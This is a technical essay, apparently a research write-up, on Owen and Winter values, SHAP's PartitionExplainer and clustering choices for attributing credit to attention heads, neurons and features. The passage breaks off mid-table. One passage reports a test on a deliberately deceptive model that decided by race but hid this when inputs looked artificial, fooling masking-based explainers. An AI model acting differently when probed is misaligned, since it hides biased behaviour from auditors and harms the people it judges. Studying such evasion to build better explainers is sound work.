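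The rule about orders now applies at every level, so the members of each cluster must enter consecutively. In the tree (((a, b), c), d), a and b must be neighbors, and c must come immediately before or after the pair. This leaves 8 of the 24 possible orders. In general, a tree that splits every cluster in two allows 2^(n−1) orders of n components, because either side of each of its n − 1 splits can enter first. With eight components, it allows 128 of the 40,320 possible orders.

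The result is usually called the Winter value. With one level of groups it equals the Owen value, and with no groups it equals the Shapley value. The rule about totals also holds here, so subdividing a cluster differently changes its members' credits but not their sum.

Fulop uses this distinction to correct the documentation of SHAP, an open-source library for explaining predictions. Because SHAP's PartitionExplainer works through many nested levels, Fulop argues that it computes a special case of the Winter value, in which every split has two branches. The explainer's current reference page still uses the term "Owen values", while a newer tutorial, *Simple California Demo 2.0*, says that recursive Owen values are sometimes called Winter values. Both names refer to the same calculation. For a tree as small as ((a, b), c), the Owen and Winter values are equal.

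Because the method has two names, people may have missed how widely it was already used. The 2022 survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* said that games with nested groups had yet to receive attention in the field, although PartitionExplainer was already computing values for them. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) later used the Winter value explicitly to estimate how much each part of a graph is worth as training data.

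### How PartitionExplainer builds and descends the tree

PartitionExplainer's players are inputs, such as the columns of a table, the words of a text or the regions of an image. For tables, SHAP builds the tree from a background dataset. By default it uses correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two columns, so columns that rise and fall together are close and columns that always move in opposite directions are farthest apart. Users can choose another measure, such as cosine, Jaccard or Dice, or supply their own tree.

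The source file, SHAP's *_partition.py*, shows how the explainer descends the tree. In an older version of the file, the procedure is:

1. Run the model with every input masked (the equivalent of ablation) and with every input intact. The difference between the two scores is the credit to divide.
2. At the top split, run the model with only the left cluster intact, then with only the right one. This completes a set of four scores: neither cluster, left only, right only and both.
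3. For each cluster, calculate how much it adds when the other is absent and when the other is present. Give each of these two contributions half the weight.
4. Split each cluster in the same way, once for each contribution, and halve the weights again.
5. At a single input, add the weighted contribution to that input's credit.

The three-component example needs three splits:

| Split | Neither | Left only | Right only | Both | Weight |
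|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and c | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| a and b, with c absent | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1/2 |
| a and b, with c present | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1/2 |

At the first split, c adds 0 without the pair and 4 with it, so its credit is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. In the second row, a adds 6 before b and 0 after it, and in the third row it adds 10 or 0. Each of these four contributions has weight 1/4, so a's credit is (6 + 0 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 4, the same as its Owen value.

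Each row also contains the four scores needed for a second difference. The interaction between {a, b} and c is 10 − 6 − 0 + 0 = 4. The interaction between a and b is −6 without c and −10 with it, which shows that they are redundant. So PartitionExplainer collects the scores needed to measure the interaction between the two halves of every cluster it splits. But by default it gives half of each interaction to each half of the cluster and reports only the credits, which hide interactions just as plain Shapley values do.

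A faster setting measures each cluster in only one context, with its neighbors either absent or present. It sets aside the interaction at each split and later shares it among all the inputs below. With the neighbors absent, the credits in the example become 4.33, 4.33 and 1.33, because the interaction of 4 between the pair and c is shared equally among three inputs instead of between two clusters.

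### What a complete explanation costs

For a balanced tree, in which every split divides a cluster in half, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of components. SHAP's *Exact explainer* page puts this on the order of M² for M inputs, compared with 2^M for exact Shapley values. Each level has twice as many clusters as the one above, and the explainer must examine each cluster in twice as many contexts, so the number of splits to evaluate quadruples with each level. Since every split takes two runs, a balanced tree with n components takes (2n² + 4) / 3 runs when n is a power of two.

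The saving depends on the shape of the tree. In the worst case, the tree is a chain that splits off one component at a time, and the explainer tests every possible subset.

| Components | Runs, balanced tree | Runs, chain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44 | 256 |
| 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 684 | about 4 billion |
| 64 | 2,732 | about 10^19 |
| 1,024 | 699,052 | about 10^308 |

The choice of linkage rule therefore matters in practice, because single linkage tends to produce chains. Even with a balanced tree, dividing credit exactly among 1,024 components takes 699,052 runs, while measuring every pairwise interaction takes about 525,000. At this size, a partition explainer needs fewer runs than a survey of pairs only if it starts from clusters or stops early.

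Nesting still makes the calculation possible. For 1,000 components in 50 flat groups of 20, the ordinary Owen value has 2^68 terms per component, because the formula considers every subset of the other 49 groups and every subset of the 19 other members. CoalitionExplainer, a newer SHAP tool that allows more than two branches at a split, has the same problem because its computation at each level grows as 2^K for K branches.

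For tables, each run in these counts is a batch of predictions. The explainer replaces the masked columns with values from each row of the background data, 100 rows by default, and averages the model's predictions. Explaining one prediction from eight columns with a balanced tree therefore takes about 4,400 predictions. In the tutorial on California house prices, which has eight columns, 100 explanations took 4.85 seconds, compared with 10.06 seconds for exact Shapley values. The gap would be much bigger with more inputs.

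### When the budget runs out

PartitionExplainer usually stops before it reaches the bottom of a large tree. The older source file sets a default budget of 500 runs, enough to finish a balanced tree with 16 inputs but not one with 32. The explainer uses these runs on the clusters with the largest weighted contributions. When it stops, it divides any credit still assigned to a whole cluster equally among that cluster's members, as Fulop explains.

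In the three-component example, stopping after the first split would leave a credit of 8 on the cluster {a, b}. Dividing it equally gives a and b 4 each, which happens to be correct. If a produced the whole effect and b none of it, they would still receive 4 each instead of 8 and 0. Equal credits within a cluster can therefore mean either that the members matter equally or that the explainer never split the cluster. The software also keeps the credits it left on each cluster, so a user can check which is the case.

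The search order can also hide important components. If a cluster's members make large positive and negative contributions, its total may be near zero, so the explainer would split it last. For example, if a cluster contained both name movers and negative name movers from the indirect object identification task, the explainer might run out of budget before splitting it, and every head in it would appear unimportant.

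### Faster searches in images

Images have too many pixels for a complete calculation, so some methods search only part of the tree. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022) divide an image into quarters and compute exact Shapley values for the four quarters, which takes 16 runs. They discard any quarter whose credit does not exceed a threshold and divide the rest again. If k of the n pixels matter, this takes at most 16 × k × log₄(n) runs. For 100 relevant pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 image, the limit is 16,000 runs, while a complete binary tree would need about 700 billion.

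Their method gives exact Shapley values if the model outputs "yes" whenever at least one relevant pixel is present. A model that detects infected cells in a blood smear roughly meets this condition, at least for patches large enough to show a cell. On synthetic shapes, malaria slides and traffic lights, the method was 10 to 100 times faster than other Shapley-based explainers, including PartitionExplainer, and located the relevant areas more accurately. But when it divided the malaria slides into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, the map failed because the model could not recognize a cell from any single patch that small.

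The same shortcut would be risky for a network's components. Suppose a model needs two heads in different clusters to produce the right answer. Both clusters would receive credit at the top level. But the search then tests each cluster with everything outside it masked, so neither head would have any effect and the method would miss both. The method works when components are substitutes, but it fails when they depend on components in other clusters.

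A better tree can also reduce the number of runs. For images, PartitionExplainer repeatedly cuts rectangles in half along their longer side, regardless of what they contain. In *ShapBPT* (2026), Rashid, Amparore and colleagues instead build the tree from the image by merging neighboring regions with similar colors, favoring small, compact ones. They still split the cluster with the most credit first. Their method usually needed fewer runs to isolate the object the model had recognized. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also uses nested image regions, such as a car and its parts.

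Rashid and colleagues describe the complete calculation as exponential in the tree's depth d, of order 4^d. This agrees with SHAP's quadratic figure, because a balanced tree of depth d has 2^d components and 4^d is the square of 2^d.

### When the tree makes no difference

According to SHAP, PartitionExplainer's values are the same as ordinary Shapley values if the model is linear. In that case, each input contributes a fixed amount whatever else is present, so the order in which inputs are added does not matter. The two sets of values also match for models with interactions, provided no interaction involves more than two components.

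The formulas of He and colleagues show why. They break the score into dividends, where the dividend of a set is the part of its score that its smaller subsets do not account for. If the score with everything ablated is 0, the dividend of a pair is the second difference used to measure interaction. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the set's members. The Owen value first divides it equally among the groups those members belong to, then divides each group's share equally among the set's members in that group. Both rules give each component half of a pair's dividend, whether or not the two are in the same group. The Winter value does the same.

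The example has six dividends that are not zero:

| Set | Dividend | Shapley split (a, b, c) | Owen split (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |
| b | 6 | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 6, 0 |
| a, b | −6 | −3, −3, 0 | −3, −3, 0 |
| a, c | 4 | 2, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 2 |
| b, c | 4 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2 |
| a, b, c | −4 | −1.33, −1.33, −1.33 | −1, −1, −2 |
| Total | 10 | 3.67, 3.67, 2.67 | 4, 4, 2 |

The two sets of credits differ only because of the three-way dividend. That dividend is negative because c adds 4 when at least one of a and b is present, so the two pairwise dividends count the same 4 twice.

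This also helps explain why Fulop found PartitionExplainer's values very close to exact Shapley values for 100 California house-price predictions. A better explanation than the tutorial's is that interactions among three or more inputs were weak in this model or mostly cancelled out. The tutorial suggests that the values are close because the explainer tests every input with all the others masked and with all the others present, and these two results bound the input's credit. The results do not always bound it. For example, if any two of three components are enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, each component adds 0 in both tests but has a Shapley value of 1/3. Close agreement does not show that the inputs act independently, because pairwise interactions of any size would not affect it.

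### Adapting the method to internal components

The mathematics requires only a value function and a tree, so the players can also be attention heads, neurons or sparse-autoencoder features. But ablating an internal component differs from masking an input, and a researcher has to make several choices that the standard software does not make.

The first is the ablation baseline. For tables, the explainer fills in masked columns from many background rows and averages the resulting outputs. Mean ablation, which is common inside networks, averages the activations first and runs the model once. The results can differ. Suppose a later neuron outputs the amount by which a component's activation exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise, and the activation is 0 on half the data and 2 on the other half. Averaging the neuron's outputs gives 0.5, but applying the neuron to the average activation, which is 1, gives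 0. Teneggi and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent if the model is linear and the inputs are independent, but neither condition holds for the components of a typical network.

The second choice is what data to build the tree from. Correlations are easy to calculate for a table, because each row has one number per column. But a neuron has a separate activation at every token, and an attention head outputs a vector. The researcher must decide whether a player is a component at one token or across the whole prompt, and how to reduce vectors to a single similarity. Correlation, the default, also ignores how components affect the output, as in the earlier three-neuron example.

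Many of the groupings described earlier are also flat lists instead of trees. ADAG, for example, can sort neurons into 64 clusters. Treating these as 64 branches of a single split would require up to 2^64 scores. A researcher would first need to group the clusters into a tree, and this second grouping would affect the credit each cluster receives.

The third difference is that components affect one another. Masking one column of a table leaves the other columns unchanged, but ablating an early head changes what later heads receive. "Intact" can therefore mean that a later component runs normally on its altered input, or that it keeps its activation from the original run. Suppose an early head finds a name and a later head copies it to the output, which gives a score of 1. If the later head runs normally, the score is 0 unless both heads are intact, so each receives 1/2. If the later head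 keeps its original activation, it produces the name even when the early head is ablated, so it receives 1 and the early head receives 0. The first version includes a component's effects through later components, while the second measures only its direct effect. Either version is legitimate, but mixing them within one tree would make the credits meaningless.

Clustering may also reduce how often the explainer tests the model on unnatural inputs. Fulop tried PartitionExplainer on a deceptive model built from data on criminal defendants. The model based its decisions entirely on race, but ignored race when its input looked artificial, as masked inputs often do. An explainer that masks inputs in arbitrary combinations failed to detect the role of race. PartitionExplainer detected it, though it also gave considerable credit to irrelevant inputs, and the test covered only one type of deception.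 Inside a network, ablating components that normally fire together as a group could similarly avoid combinations of activations that the model never produces, but this would need its own test.

### Uses on heads, neurons and features

Applications of this kind are hard to find. The studies below compute Shapley values for internal components, but none arranges the components in a tree of clusters learned from data.

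*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) treats individual neural units as players, as Ghorbani and Zou did. Its main extension is to outputs with many parts. If a network generates images of faces, each unit receives a separate credit for every pixel, so each unit's credits form an image. The units can enter in any order and are not grouped.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) comes closer, because it divides credit within a larger unit. An attention head has three inputs. The queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and the values determine what it copies. The method treats these inputs as three players and uses their Shapley values to divide the head's total importance. Each player carries information from either the original prompt or a contrasting one. This resembles the bottom level of a partition tree, but the groups come from the architecture. Three players have only eight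 combinations, so no clustering is necessary.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) does not use a tree, but it measures the model's score for all 1,024 subsets of ten GPT-2 heads from the indirect object identification task, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. A balanced tree over ten heads requires only 76 of those scores. Anyone with the full set could calculate the credits under every possible tree and compare them with the exact Shapley values without running the model again.

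## How does the choice of clusters change the credit each component gets?

In the three-component example, a and b each received a credit of 4 and c received 2. That result came from a tree that put a and b together. Suppose a fires on the same prompts as c instead, so a clustering algorithm builds the tree ((a, c), b). All eight scores stay the same, but b must now enter before or after the other two:

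| Order of entry | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| c, a, b | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Components a and b still have the same effect in every combination, yet a now gets 4 and b gets 3. The third possible tree, ((b, c), a), gives 3 to a and 4 to b.

The difference comes from the three-way dividend of −4, the part of the joint score that remains after subtracting the contributions of single components and pairs. In a tree of three components, the one that splits off first gets half of this dividend and the others get a quarter each. Moving a component between these positions changes its credit by 1, a quarter of the dividend's size. The range of possible credit is wider for interactions among more components. In a tree with two branches at every split, one member of a five-way interaction can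 receive from 1/16 to 1/2 of the dividend, while the Shapley value always gives it 1/5.

### Redundant components and the symmetry axiom

Suppose three identical heads, a, b and c, can each produce the right answer alone, so the score is 1 if at least one of them is intact. In any order, the first head to enter gets all the credit. Without groups, each head is first in a third of the orders, so it gets 1/3. If a and b form a group, c is first in half of the allowed orders, so it gets 1/2, while a and b get 1/4 each.

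The Shapley value's symmetry axiom requires equal credit for any two components that add the same amount to every set of the other components. The Owen value guarantees this only for two components in the same group. It also guarantees equal total credit for two groups that add the same amount to every set of the other groups.

There is a good argument that grouping corrects a bias instead of creating one. Suppose a larger autoencoder splits one feature into near-copies a and b, and c is a separate backup. In the smaller autoencoder, the original feature and the backup each got 1/2 of the credit. After the split, ungrouped Shapley values would raise the feature's total to 2/3, or to 10/11 with ten copies, although the model hasn't changed. Grouping the copies keeps their total at 1/2.

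*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with the inputs of ordinary prediction models. When many inputs carry the same information, each gets so little credit that a less useful but independent input can outrank them all. In the paper's model of credit card default, a customer's credit limit ranked above each of six monthly bill amounts, but the six bills as a group ranked above the credit limit.

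The argument doesn't apply if a, b and c are three separate heads that happen to do the same job. In that case, c gets twice as much credit as each of the others only because the clustering algorithm left it out of their cluster, perhaps by a tiny margin. The credits alone don't show whether we have this case or the one with split features.

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* gives less convincing reasons for using the weaker axiom on images. It argues that symmetry across the whole image is unrealistic because pixels in different places are rarely interchangeable. But if no two pixels are interchangeable, the original axiom never applies and does no harm. The paper also argues that Shapley values give no credit to a pixel whose neighbors can replace it. They do give it credit, as in the example of the three redundant heads, where each head gets credit because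 it matters when it enters first.

The paper then proposes that if a group as a whole never changes the score, every member should get zero credit. The Owen value does not satisfy this rule. If a group contains a name mover that adds 1 and a negative name mover that subtracts 1, the group's total is 0, but the Owen value gives its members 1 and −1.

### Adding up the members or treating the group as one player

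There are two common ways to credit a whole cluster. One is to calculate ordinary Shapley values for its members and add them up. The other is to use the quotient game, which treats each cluster as a single player.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, used the first method on a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. They measured the similarity of two features with Kendall's tau, which compares how often the features rank a pair of customers in the same order and in opposite orders. They then grouped the features into 12 clusters by complete linkage and added up the Shapley values in each. They reasoned that a group of correlated features might be among the most important influences on a prediction even if no single member was. They used the same clusters for every customer, because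 separate clusters would make explanations hard to compare.

Adding up the Shapley values of a cluster's members can give a different total from treating the cluster as a single player. In the a, b, c example, the values of a and b add up to 7.33, but the pair gets 8 as a single player. With three redundant heads, the values of any two add up to 2/3, but the pair gets 1/2 as a single player. The gap can grow with the size of the cluster. If nine of ten redundant heads form a cluster, their values add up to 0.9, but the cluster gets 1/2.

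The Shapley value splits each interaction's dividend equally among the components involved, while the quotient game splits it equally among their clusters. A cluster gets the same share either way if the interaction lies within one cluster, or if it involves the same number of components from every cluster it reaches. Every pairwise interaction meets this condition, so a cluster's two totals can differ only if some interaction among three or more components includes unequal numbers of components from the clusters it reaches.

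In *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, Sussek and Heindorf (2026) explain predictions about networks that change through timestamped events, such as one user contacting another. One of their explainers gives credit to whole events, and a second divides an event's credit among its features. If both used ordinary Shapley values, the features' credits might not add up to the event's credit. Sussek and Heindorf chose Owen values to avoid this mismatch, because the credits of a cluster's members then add up to the credit the cluster gets as a single player.

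They also found a faster way to estimate the features' credits. They sample k sets of other events and l sets of the event's own features, then run the model on every combination. This takes on the order of k × l runs, while the number of runs needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of events and features. The same approach should work for a cluster of heads or neurons.

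Even with the same clusters and the same totals, the members' credits depend on the rule for dividing each cluster's total. For their credit card model, Miroshnikov and colleagues used the two-step Shapley value. It calculates Shapley values inside the group with everything else ablated, then adjusts each member's value by the same amount so that they sum to the group's credit as a single player. When a and c are grouped in the example, their Shapley values inside the group are 8 and 2, but the group's credit is 7, so each loses 1.5. This leaves 6.5 for a and 0.5 for c, compared with Owen values of 4 and 3. Because the division rule can matter as much as the clusters, a study that reports only its clusters is incomplete.

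### Why dependent inputs make credit unstable

The value function also needs a rule for what replaces the absent players. Suppose a model reads two thermometers in the same room, and a researcher keeps the first reading, 30 degrees, but removes the second. In the conditional game, the replacement comes from examples that match the known reading, so it will be close to 30. In the marginal game, it comes from any example in the dataset and might be 10. For a model f with inputs X, the two value functions are:

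- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S], the average prediction given the inputs in S.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], the average prediction when the inputs in S keep their values and the rest come from random examples.

Miroshnikov and colleagues consider models of the form (1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2 + x3, where x1 and x2 are almost identical and all inputs average zero. The predictions barely change between α = 0, where the model uses x1 and x2 equally, and α = 1, where it doesn't use x2. In the marginal game, x1 and x2 get credits of (1 + α)x1 and (1 − α)x2, which depend heavily on α, while in the conditional game their credits stay close to x1 and x2 for any α.

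They prove more generally that the conditional Shapley values of two models never differ by more than the models' predictions do, if both differences are root-mean-square averages over the data. The marginal game has no such limit when inputs are strongly dependent, so two models with nearly identical predictions can have very different marginal Shapley values.

The researchers also tested this with two tree-based models trained on the same 25,000 examples. The correct output was three times the product of x2 and x3, plus a little noise, and x1 closely tracked x2. The models' predictions differed by 0.09, but their marginal credits for x1 and x2 differed by 0.181 and 0.186, because one model's output barely depended on x1 and the other's depended on it heavily. When the researchers treated x1 and x2 as one player, the difference in credit fell to 0.052.

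Grouping works here because the pair is independent of x3. When groups are independent, the replacement values have the same distribution whether they come from examples that match the intact groups or from examples chosen at random. The conditional and marginal games therefore give every set of whole groups the same value, so the marginal credits of groups become as stable as the conditional ones.

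The guarantee covers single-player credits and totals of Owen values, but not totals of ordinary Shapley values if the groups interact. It also does not generally make the credits of individual members stable. This may help explain why grouping alone did not reconcile two methods tested by Aas and colleagues, who added up ordinary Shapley values within 12 groups of features. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk of default most when they accounted for dependence and lowered it most when they assumed independence.

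Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster inputs by the maximal information coefficient to find groups that are nearly independent. This measure lays grids of different sizes over a scatter plot of two variables, calculates how well a point's column predicts its row, and takes the highest result after adjusting for grid size. The coefficient is 0 only if the variables are independent, and unlike correlation it can detect curves and circles. In a test with seven variables in three independent groups, it recovered all three groups. Correlation with the same cutoff joined only two variables and left the other five separate.

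The coefficient compares only two variables at a time. Suppose components A and B fire independently, each half the time, and C fires when exactly one of them does. Every pair is independent, so the coefficient would be 0 for all three pairs, even though A and B together determine C.

### Which assumptions fail inside a network

These stability results are for a model's inputs and do not carry over directly to its internal components. Clusters of components are very unlikely to be independent, because every component responds to the same prompt and later components read what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. The two games still agree approximately if the dependence between clusters is weak, but nobody appears to have measured how strong it is for clusters of heads, neurons or features.

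The theorems also assume that the output is a fixed function of the players. Inside a network, this is true only if every intact component keeps its original activation. The marginal game averages outputs over many replacement values, so its scores can differ from those under zero or mean ablation even if the clusters are independent.

It is also unclear whether interpretability researchers should want this kind of stability. Miroshnikov and colleagues recommend the marginal game when the purpose is to explain the model rather than the data. In their experiment, one model relied on x1 and the other did not, so accurate descriptions of their mechanisms should differ. Grouping x1 with x2 makes the credits agree by hiding which of the two each model uses. This is reasonable for interchangeable copies of a feature, but it would be a serious problem if the purpose were to find the heads that perform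 a task.

### Do clusters need to be consistent across levels?

O-Shap requires a tree to have the positive T-property as well as grouping similar members. This property means that if a model recognizes a category in one segment of an image, such as a dog in a segment showing a dog's face, it should also recognize that category in every larger segment containing the first. The paper says that Owen values can be misleading without this property. To build the tree, the method finds segments with an edge detector, then repeatedly merges neighboring segments that get similar scores from the model when everything else is masked.

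This property does not determine the credits. If restoring a component never lowers the score, every cluster scores at least as high as any of its parts, so every possible tree has the property. This is true in the a, b, c example, where the three trees give three different sets of credits. Credits can also add up without the property, because Owen values add up in any tree.

The proof that O-Shap's own trees have the property assumes that a merged segment scores about the average of its parts. Interactions break this assumption. Suppose two heads each score 1 alone but interfere with each other and score 0 together. The method would merge them because their separate scores are identical, and the merged cluster would violate the property.

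The experiments covered five image datasets (brain scans, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet-S50, CelebA faces and PASCAL VOC 2012) and one table of census data. The researchers compared their segments with the rectangles that SHAP uses and with segments from SLIC, which groups pixels by color and position, but only by looking at heatmaps. Their main numerical results, from ImageNet-S50, compare O-Shap with other explainers. The two strongest of these were standard SHAP and h-SHAP, a method by Teneggi and colleagues that divides images into quarters.

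| Measure (higher is better) | O-Shap | SHAP | h-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.478 |
| Match with the object's bounding box | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 |
| F1 | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.411 |
| AUC | 0.587 | 0.559 | 0.573 |

O-Shap clearly leads only in overlap with the object's outline, and it comes third on bounding boxes. These explainers differ in more than their segments, so the scores do not show whether consistency across levels caused any improvement. The localization scores are also higher when credit falls on the labeled object, regardless of what the model used. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, an accurate explanation would credit the water and score badly.

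### Linkage, cut height and the number of clusters

Even with a fixed similarity measure, routine clustering settings can change the credits a great deal. Suppose there are four identical heads, A, B, C and D, and any one of them is enough for a score of 1. Their similarities are 0.90 for A and B, 0.85 for B and C, 0.80 for C and D, 0.50 for A and C and for B and D, and 0.30 for A and D. Single linkage builds a chain by joining A and B, then adding C, then D. Complete linkage joins A with B and C with D, then merges the two pairs.

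| Clusters | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Either linkage, cut at 0.87: {A, B}, C, D | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Single linkage, cut at 0.82: {A, B, C}, D | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Complete linkage, cut at 0.60: {A, B}, {C, D} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Single linkage, full tree | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Complete linkage, full tree | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

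D's credit ranges from 1/4 to 1/2, though D does exactly what the other components do. With single linkage and the full tree, D gets four times as much credit as A. The credits do not steadily rise or fall as the clusters get larger. A single cluster containing every component gives the same credits as no clustering, so the distortion is greatest somewhere in between.

Rules that choose the number of clusters automatically have their own settings. Aas and colleagues used a penalty formula with a tuning parameter that affects the number of clusters. They set it to 0.1 instead of the default of 1, and acknowledged that their similarity measure and clustering method were "not canonical in any sense".

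Miroshnikov and colleagues tested several cut heights on their credit card data, which had 20 inputs. Heights of 0.46, 0.49, 0.62 and 0.77 gave 15, 12, 10 and 6 groups, respectively. They compared the credits from two models with similar accuracy. With six groups, the models differed about as much in their group credits as in their predictions. But for one set of four inputs, the total difference in individual credits grew as the set merged into larger groups, partly because the total then covered more inputs. A coarser cut can therefore make group credits more reliable without making the individual credits within each group more reliable.

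### Clustering and measuring on the same data

Using the same prompts to choose the clusters and measure their credits can also create false differences between clusters. Suppose 20 heads all have a true effect of 1, but random variation between prompts gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.5. If a researcher splits the heads into a strong and a weak cluster by measured effect, the clusters will average about 1.4 and 0.6. On new prompts, both would average about 1, because the original difference came entirely from sorting the heads by chance variation.

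Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) studied the statistical version of this problem in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They generated 100 points from a single bell-shaped distribution, so there were no real clusters, and used average linkage to divide them into three. Over 2,000 such datasets, a standard test for a difference between cluster averages gave significant results far too often. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) addresses the same problem for k-means, and *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) tests whether a particular variable really separates two clusters.

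Gao and colleagues solve this by comparing the observed difference only with differences in datasets that would have produced the same clusters. In one of their examples, the centers of two clusters were 4 units apart. When they moved the clusters closer together or farther apart, the algorithm still found the same two clusters as long as the distance was at least 2.8. A distance of 4 is much less surprising when it is compared only with distances of at least 2.8.

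Reusing data can also hide a relationship. *Inferring independent sets of Gaussian variables after thresholding correlations* (2022) concerns variables that researchers have grouped by applying a cutoff to their correlations. These groups are separate because the correlations between them were low in that sample, so the same sample tends to understate how dependent they are. Similarly, clusters of components may look closer to independent on the prompts used to form them than on other prompts. This is a particular concern for the stability results above, which require independent groups.

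The risk is greatest when the clustering uses effects on the output. ADAG groups neurons by their contributions to particular answers, and O-Shap merges segments by the model's scores. Clustering by activations carries less risk, because chance similarities in activation don't necessarily match chance variation in the effects of ablation. But an unusual prompt can still influence both the activations and the ablation effects.

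### Held-out prompts and repeated clustering

The simplest remedy is to form the clusters on one set of prompts and measure credit on another, since every head or neuron then has a cluster before the new prompts arrive. Gao and colleagues warn that splitting the data does not solve their problem, but they cluster observations rather than components, so they must use the new data to assign each new observation to a cluster before testing it.

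The second set works only if the researcher fixes the linkage, cut height, number of clusters and division rule in advance. Changing the cut after seeing the new credits would bring back the original problem. Splitting the data by template or topic is also better than splitting it at random, because if both sets contain questions about state capitals in the same wording, the second will repeat many of the first set's accidental patterns.

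Held-out prompts prevent the reuse of chance variation, but they don't show how much the credits depend on the clustering method. To measure that, a researcher can resample the first set of prompts, vary the linkage and the number of clusters, and calculate the credits for each clustering. As a related check, *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to hierarchical clustering to test each merge validly under any linkage, and uses the number of clusters found in repeated runs to judge how stable the results are.

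Ten clusters can form about 34 million different trees with two branches at each split, but all of them use the same 1,024 scores. Once a researcher has those scores, they can calculate credits for another tree over the same clusters without running the model again, although new clusters require new scores.

The range of credits is more informative than the average because it shows how much the choice of tree matters, while the average would be the same whether or not the choice mattered. Across the three possible trees in the a, b, c example, credit ranges from 3 to 4 for a and b, and from 2 to 3 for c. The averages are 3.67 each for a and b and 2.67 for c, which are their Shapley values. The average equals the Shapley value whenever it includes every way of assigning the components to positions in a tree, because all orders of entry then count equally.

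The ranges should be for individual components or for sets chosen in advance, such as the three name movers, because "cluster 7" may contain different heads in each run. If a component's credit varies widely but the total for its set is steady, the total is safer to report.

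## Which interactions do clusters hide, and can groups be chosen to keep them?

The dividends that explained why different trees give different credits also show what a measurement between two groups contains. They are called Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi, and every set of components has one. The dividend of a set T is

w(T) = v(T) − (the dividends of all smaller sets inside T, including the empty set)

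The dividends of all subsets of S therefore add up to v(S). *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) uses this property to split the total effect of a network's inputs, v(everything) − v(nothing), into one term for each non-empty subset.

The same property shows what the interaction between groups A and B measures. The score v(A and B) includes the dividend of every set inside the two groups combined. Subtracting v(A) and v(B) removes every set that lies wholly inside one group. This subtracts the empty set's term twice, so adding v(nothing) restores it once. What remains is

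interaction of A and B = sum of w(T) over all sets T with at least one member in A and at least one in B

Interactions inside A are part of the group's main effect, v(A) − v(nothing), not this sum, and they can't be distinguished there from the separate effects of A's members. For two groups of 20, the sum has about 1.1 trillion terms, of which only 400 are interactions between pairs of components.

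If other components stay intact during the test, the sum also includes the dividends of sets that contain some of them. This explains the earlier example of three heads, any one of which is enough for the right answer. Each head has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and all three together have 1. The interaction between two of the heads is therefore −1 when the third is ablated and −1 + 1 = 0 when it is intact.

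How complicated an interaction looks can also depend on the starting point. Gong and colleagues start from the intact model and expand the damage from ablation into interaction terms. The same three heads then have one non-zero term instead of seven, because ablating them does no damage until all three are gone.

### How opposite interactions cancel

Suppose group A contains a1 and a2, and group B contains b1 and b2. Each component adds 1 to the score on its own. The pair (a1, b1) has a dividend of +3, the pair (a2, b2) has −3, and all other dividends are zero.

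| Sets compared | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| {a1, a2} and {b1, b2} | 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 | 0 |
| a1 and b1 | 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 | 3 |
| a2 and b2 | −1 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −3 |
| a1 and b2 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 | 0 |
| a2 and b1 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 | 0 |

From the first row alone, the groups would appear to work independently. Splitting both groups reveals two strong interactions. Splitting only A would also reveal them here, because a1 has an interaction of 3 with the whole of B and a2 has −3. But if both interactions involved a1, one with b1 and one with b2, we would have to split B to separate them.

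Some interactions depend on a third group, so they stay hidden however finely a researcher splits the other two. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* gives an example with three on/off inputs and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are on. If masked inputs take random values, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when only one or two inputs are known. Every pair then has a dividend of zero, and the whole effect is in the three-way term. Some standard pairwise scores are also zero, but others spread the three-way term over the pairs and give them scores of 1/4 or −1/4, as if the inputs interacted two at a time. If the three inputs are in different groups, testing any two groups with the third masked gives zero. Repeating the test with the third group intact reveals the interaction.

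### Why similar components may not interact

Two heads can be perfectly correlated and still combine in any of three ways. Suppose heads A and B always fire together, each with an activation of 1, and a later neuron takes their sum as input.

| What the later neuron outputs | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
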